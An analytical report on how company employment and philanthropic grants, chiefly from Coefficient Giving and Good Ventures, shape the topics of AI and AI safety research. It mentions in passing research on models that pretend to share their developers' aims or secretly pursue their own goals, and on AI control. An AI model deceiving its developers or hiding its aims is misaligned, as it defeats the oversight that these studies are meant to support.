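Companies may choose researchers whose work already suits them. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) followed the careers of 60,701 AI researchers, about 8% of whom had moved from universities to companies. Those who moved had published more than the others and had more citations per paper, which suggests that companies were hiring people who already stood out. Anyone who simply compared company and university papers would therefore credit the companies for talent the researchers already had.

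A better test is to follow the same people over time. Jurowetzki and colleagues did this in 2025 with 143,000 researchers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of studies on scientific novelty. The longer researchers spent in industry, the less novel and less cited their published work became. It also became less disruptive, meaning later papers were less likely to cite it instead of the older work it built on.

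This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that company teams' papers were more likely to be highly cited. Both findings could be true if companies hire very successful academics whose citations then fall but stay above average.

Among these studies, the one by Jurowetzki and colleagues gives the best evidence that company employment changes research. The evidence is not conclusive, because researchers may join a company after their interests have changed, and the company may keep their most original work secret. The study measures novelty, so it cannot show whether researchers moved to the topics the company favoured.

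A company can change a field by funding only people whose questions already suit it. Those people can then write more papers and train more students than their colleagues, even though none of them has changed topic. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside AI. Of 295 papers on social media in leading journals, 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tenth of the authors had 79% of the years of company support. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say this does not prove that companies redirected the research.

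Researchers may also have changed methods because the new ones worked. Deep learning beat its rivals at recognising images and speech, so many academics would have taken it up without company money. In the 1980s, DARPA's government-funded yearly speech recognition tests also drew researchers to whichever methods scored best. Klinger and colleagues accept that some of the diversity they measured may have been unhelpful, for example if academics kept using old methods because they lacked the skills or computers for better ones.

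A fashion across the whole field could produce the same pattern. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analysed 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking research on ethics. Silva attributes the shift to political influence and money, but did not separate the papers by funder. The spread of chatbots gave researchers a reason to study safety however they were funded.

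Silva also found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that difference comes from the definitions. A language model had to put each paper in one category, and its instructions classed discrimination as ethics and loss of control as safety.

Counts of citations and topics cannot distinguish between these explanations. The adjustments made by Liang and colleagues account for some kinds of selection, and following individual researchers over time accounts for more. To isolate the effect of grants, a study would need to compare how topics changed among academics who narrowly won a company's grant competition and those who narrowly lost. Useful methods and fashion should affect both groups about equally. Such a study would need the companies' help because they have the lists of losing applicants.

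### The case for company research

Companies give researchers free tools as well as grants. Meta developed PyTorch and Google developed a similar program, TensorFlow. Academics can use either to study questions that neither company cares about. Houssard found that company teams documented their code better than academic teams, and that more people used the companies' code. Developers are less open with the models themselves, and withheld the training code for most of the notable models of 2025.

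Company laboratories have also produced some of the most influential safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had more citations for such work than any of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues studied. That comparison excludes OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. All of OpenAI's other work on generative AI together had fewer than 18,000. The paper's method made chatbots less likely to produce harmful answers but also much easier to sell, so its success is weak evidence about whether companies would fund safety research that does not improve a product.

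A topic's share of a field can also shrink while the number of papers on it grows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI papers are about ethics one year, and 250 of 5,000 a few years later. The share has halved from 10% to 5%, but there are two and a half times as many ethics papers. If company money paid for much of the growth in other topics, it may have taken nothing away from ethics. Most of the measures Klinger and colleagues use depend on shares, and they acknowledge that this may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

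Companies can also study the systems that people use, including models they have not released. An academic who tests a small open model may learn nothing about a much larger one. Liang and colleagues conclude that the field needs both university and company research, because universities produce more novel work and companies produce more of the leading models.

Abdalla and Abdalla favour cutting most financial ties between companies and academics, because disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. But they concede that critical research on companies' systems is nearly impossible without the companies' permission, and suggest laws that would force companies to give independent academics access. Under a similar proposal by Strauss and colleagues, academics would get limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors would get fuller access, and regulators could demand the rest.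 Because those records contain private conversations and possible evidence for lawsuits, the proposal also includes privacy safeguards and legal protection for companies that share them.

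## What philanthropic money does to the choice of safety research

A company mostly chooses research topics for its own employees, but a donor in a field as small as AI safety can influence people at dozens of organisations, because many of them have few other funders to apply to. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have provided most of the field's charitable money, chiefly through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Their grantmakers affect what researchers study by publishing lists of questions, training newcomers, choosing which organisations will grow, or ending funding.

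### Questions, trainees and growth

A single call for proposals can shift much of a funder's yearly grantmaking toward one kind of research. Open Philanthropy invited researchers to design benchmarks, standard tests of what AI models can do. By about October 2024, benchmarks and other evaluations made up 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had listed for that year. Most of those evaluation grants came from that call, according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. Its author feared that good tests would show when dangerous systems had arrived but would not stop anyone from building them.

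Open Philanthropy's next list, *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), was broader. It includes models that pretend to share their developers' aims, methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". At least seven of the areas involve studying a model's internal workings. The list has no heading for discrimination, lost jobs or misinformation, so researchers who wanted to study those had to look for another funder.

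Coefficient's grantmakers also supervise trainees in the MATS training programme. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, trainees may assess whether a subject is important and neglected, try to persuade researchers to take it up, or write a section of a future call for proposals. A newcomer can therefore learn what counts as a good question from the people who will later judge their grant application. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of this kind of training.

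Smaller funders can still get a research group started. In August 2023, four people with regranting budgets gave $143,000 to launch Timaeus, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Timaeus later merged with Resolution, whose $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving was about 1,100 times as large. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Two people can therefore often decide whether a research group expands.

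### Which subjects received the money

*A genealogy of AI safety* gives the widest breakdown by subject, classifying about $764 million of individual grants up to June 2026, nearly all made since 2015. It includes government money but leaves out donors' overall totals, which would count the same dollars twice. The table combines its figures with the analysis of Open Philanthropy's technical grants.

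| Subject | What the records show | Why the figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026 | It counts events, such as papers and new institutes, rather than dollars |
| Interpretability | About $1 million in total | General grants to groups that study it probably count under other subjects |
| Evaluation | 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024, to about October | Most came from one call for proposals |
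| Governance | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | The series skips 2019, the year of a $55 million grant |
| Training and infrastructure | $326.1 million, or 43% of the total | It includes large government programmes |

A few big decisions account for much of the movement. Recorded grants from 2014 to 2019 came to about $128 million. Two of them, $55 million to Georgetown's think tank CSET and $30 million to OpenAI, made up two-thirds of that. Because of the CSET grant, governance received at least 43% of the money in those years. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes a 46-fold rise in governance funding from 2018 to 2023, but if the yearly governance figures cover the same set of grants, governance's share fell to about 12% in 2022 and 2023. With CSET included, governance received about three times as much in 2019 as in 2023.

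The share for training and infrastructure also depends on how grants are sorted. If that 43% includes all of the $159 million recorded for Britain's AI Security Institute, removing the money lowers the share to 28%.

Grants are hardest to sort by subject when they are unrestricted. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts both grants as funding for AI control, but Redwood had no formal agenda for that subject until 2023. Open Philanthropy had funded the group before it settled on AI control.

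Interpretability is a better test of whether research follows donors' money. By one count, papers on it rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, a larger increase by far than $1 million in grants could explain. The $1 million figure is surely too low, because much of the 2025 list concerned the internal workings of models. But Anthropic and other companies did much of the best-known work, so the subject would probably have grown without philanthropy.

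*A genealogy of AI safety* also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is doubtful because the paper's sample must be missing a large part of the philanthropic money. Its records from 2024 to mid-2026 total about $335 million, less than Manifund estimates Coefficient alone gave in 2025.

Missing records may also explain an alarming result in the analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants. Technical funding, excluding evaluations, appeared to fall 83%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. But Coefficient later said it had committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, six times what the analysis had found. The difference probably comes partly from definitions and partly from grants that the funder had not yet published.

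In September 2026 Coefficient named four large recent grants: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood, $68 million for Epoch AI and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If Resolution and Tsimerman's institute count as theory, theory received 55% of this money.

Four grants that the funder chose to mention can't establish a trend. But theory had seemed to be dying out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of it began, shifted from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Resolution's grant alone equals a fifth of all the funding recorded in *A genealogy of AI safety*, which stops the month before the announcement.

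### What happened when Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, decided to stop funding a handful of subjects. It said they made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. For scale, Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and 5% of a budget that size would be $50 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave away that year.

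The foundation's announcement did not list the affected areas, but people affected by the decision identified farmed insects and shrimp, wild animals, and digital minds. Digital minds research is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore it as a new area, so Good Ventures was mainly declining to start funding it.

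Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, lost support for work on invertebrates and wild animals that had made up much of its recent output. According to a speculative estimate in a reply to the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the change also cost it significant funding for research on digital sentience. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, agreed to support the insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities raised some money for digital sentience but secured no long-term commitments.

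Other funders have since taken an interest in digital minds. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has run a private fund for the subject, and the Swiss grantmaker Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its priorities. Neither has published what it spends on this work, so outsiders cannot tell whether they filled the gap. By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly reversed itself and was again willing to consider grants on digital minds, right-of-centre AI policy and some broad research on humanity's future.

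Good Ventures said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", and that the decision did not reflect the value of the recipients' work. Its leaders wanted to work on fewer subjects that they believed in more and had time to engage with. Moskovitz added that, besides costing money, some grants took up his attention, caused him stress and reduced his political influence. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think the case for AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

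Moskovitz wanted other donors to share the responsibility. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, so that its choices would no longer be his, but his staff persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. They had reason to think so, because in 2019 his grantmakers had funded a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city held Moskovitz responsible.

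Oliver Habryka, who later founded Lightcone Commons, argued that the strange questions had attracted many of the field's best thinkers and some of its other donors. He feared that researchers would avoid anything that might embarrass Moskovitz, including subjects that nobody had formally dropped. Research avoided for this reason would not appear in a list of cancelled grants. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect but said he had not intended one.

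The boundary Good Ventures drew was also open to dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, argued that studying what AI systems want could help people strike deals with them, for example by rewarding a system that admitted its aims conflicted with its developers'. Wei Dai, an independent thinker on AI, replied that such a system would probably suspect a trick. If Greenblatt is right, research on digital minds is partly safety research, and a donor who stops funding it to focus on safety also drops some safety work.

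### Does the donors' philosophy distort AI research?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ideas behind this money have distorted AI research as a whole. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument. Gebru and Torres group effective altruism with six other ideologies, including transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. They trace the group back to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do nearly any mental task a person can.

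The history deserves attention, and Nick Bostrom's 1996 email gives the charge of prejudice some support. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, and a system that escaped its developers' control would be dangerous no matter who first warned of it.

Gebru and Torres next argue that billionaires who share these ideologies, or their vision of the future, have put tens of billions of dollars into the movement and so driven the race to build AGI. Most of that money must be investment in companies, because even Nirit Weiss-Blatt's high estimate for all efforts to reduce existential risk is under $3 billion. Their list of billionaires also includes people with opposing aims. Marc Andreessen's firm pays for campaigns against strict regulation, while Jaan Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. Torres replies that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less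 identical". That may be true of the distant future, but the two camps fund different things now.

Still, some donors helped start the AI race they fear. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic.

Gebru and Torres also object on engineering grounds. They say a system meant to do everything cannot be properly tested, because nobody can specify what it should and shouldn't be used for. They want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. This is a serious objection to making general systems, but a weak one to studying how to control them, because companies are building them anyway, with far more money than any charity has.

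Finally, Gebru and Torres say that talk of catastrophe diverts resources from more useful research and lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they avoid responsibility for harm they already cause. A company can use safety research as advertising, but whether donors' grants have diverted resources depends on where the money would otherwise have gone.

### Are present harms short of money?

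AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the complaint about resources in more detail, citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, along with OpenAI's grants and Britain's Alignment Project. It argues that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny makes it seem more urgent than questions such as democratic governance.

These figures show that research on future systems has rich backers. To show that this money was diverted from work on present harms, AlgorithmWatch would also need evidence that the same donors would otherwise have funded research on discrimination or surveillance. Most probably would not have, since fear of extinction brought them to the subject. People and attention are harder to replace than money. A student who might have studied biased hiring software may join a safety programme because it has a paid place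 for her, and a legislator's staff can read only so many reports.

Defenders of the donors say nobody else would pay for the questions the donors chose. For many years that was broadly true. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that academics used to dismiss alignment as "very fringe". Transformer also found that federal agencies had little interest in it. The defence is weaker now that governments in Britain, the United States and elsewhere have started their own programmes.

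Research on AI's present harms also has wealthy funders. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, which they said would spend $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its subjects as democracy, education, culture, work and security. The Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group had already joined an effort to spend $1 billion over 15 years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*. That money will fund AI tools for public defenders, social workers and others, so it is not mainly for studying harm.

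Humanity AI made its first joint grants in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for Gebru's DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, the climate and government. Another $3 million went to a programme that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI. The coalition set aside $10 million for an open call.

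Humanity AI is good evidence against the claim that nobody funds work on present harms, but weaker evidence against the claim that such work gets less money than AI safety. Its $500 million averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Much of it will pass through the ten foundations' own programmes, some of which might have made similar grants anyway. Redwood's new funding averages more than $35 million a year, 70 times DAIR's entire grant. Part of that gap reflects the cost of compute and engineers, and DAIR has other funders. But the gap also affects how many people each side can hire.

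Some safety researchers think their own field contributed to the division between AI safety and AI ethics. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* records the criticism that they dismissed ethicists too quickly, even though the two groups share technical and political problems. It also records a reply that the ethicists had been uncooperative.

### A community that judges its own work

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an AI safety "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a campus group, read the recommended books, find a job at an AI company through the forums,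 and then spread the same ideas there.

Ahmed and colleagues describe the field without measuring it, and any young discipline recruits people who share its interests. Their account becomes a serious criticism if the same circle also decides which findings are good. Transformer reports some evidence of this. Many researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum, without formal peer review. Joining the more selective Alignment Forum requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Some researchers told Krueger that they saw no need for ordinary conferences because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

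Personal ties connect the funders to the people they fund. METR has hired former Coefficient staff, and it grew out of a centre whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, found that people generally handled these relationships in good faith. But a group of friends can all overestimate the same idea, even in good faith. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Google DeepMind later cut back some of its own work on that kind of interpretability.

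In a paper quoted by Transformer, researchers who take the risks seriously compared studies of whether AI systems secretly pursue their own aims with research from about 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. They warned that enthusiasts in both fields risked reading too much into suggestive behaviour. Most papers reporting such behaviour in AI came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

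The usual defence of skipping peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. But researchers can post a paper online immediately and send it to outside reviewers later, so the need for speed is a better reason to delay peer review than to skip it.

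A more convincing reply is that the community is no longer so closed. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" among academics. The rapid growth in safety papers that Silva measured was at peer-reviewed AI conferences, and the Alignment Project has brought in economists. Outsiders may bring new methods, but mainstream interest doesn't prove that the original community chose the right questions, since academics also follow money. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made this point when they explained why their colleagues had taken up the fashionable kind of interpretability: "Funders need grant recipients."

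### Will more money widen the agenda?

Coefficient expects its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field to roughly triple in 2026. In August alone they came to $352 million. Grantmakers disagree about what limits useful spending at this scale, and some have changed their minds.

A few years ago, Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. In September 2026, Coefficient said there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time was the main limit. Both views can be true if the field has plenty of ideas but few teams. In Project Tailwind, its search for founders, Coefficient advertises "critical, unsolved problems that no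 one owns".

In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* similarly predicted that billions of dollars would arrive before the field had enough grantmakers to spend the money well, especially on small projects. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient estimated that one new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. He said that if a good candidate turned the job down, the money would often sit unspent for another year.

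A shortage of grantmakers tends to narrow the range of research that gets funded. Someone with $30 million to grant and little time will find it easier to expand a group they know than to investigate 100 strangers. Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026, and it encourages existing recipients to propose bigger budgets. This can be sensible, because a proven group is less likely to waste the money, but it also means that many of the new researchers will work on questions those groups already study.

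Growth in AI funding has also made SFF's grants less varied. AI received 86% of the fund's money in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the fund used to spread its grants more widely and gave a larger share to reducing the risk of nuclear war and preparing for disasters of any kind.

New donors with different interests could widen the agenda again. Astralis Foundation funds safety work in Asia and draws on more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years for subjects that include the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on how people develop and behave. The OpenAI Foundation is interested in AI's effects on young people. All this would still be small beside Coefficient Giving's budget, but Coefficient has described how small donors can redirect some of its money. Many of its leading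 recipients want only a minority of their income to come from Good Ventures. If an institute accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, another donor who gives it $1 million makes room for $1 million more from Good Ventures, and so helps decide where $2 million goes.

The best evidence about the supply of good small projects comes from grantmaking.ai's own competition. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 applications, but the $1 million covered only 33 awards. If all the winners were endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the same average award would have cost about $1.8 million, roughly what Coefficient committed every four hours that August.
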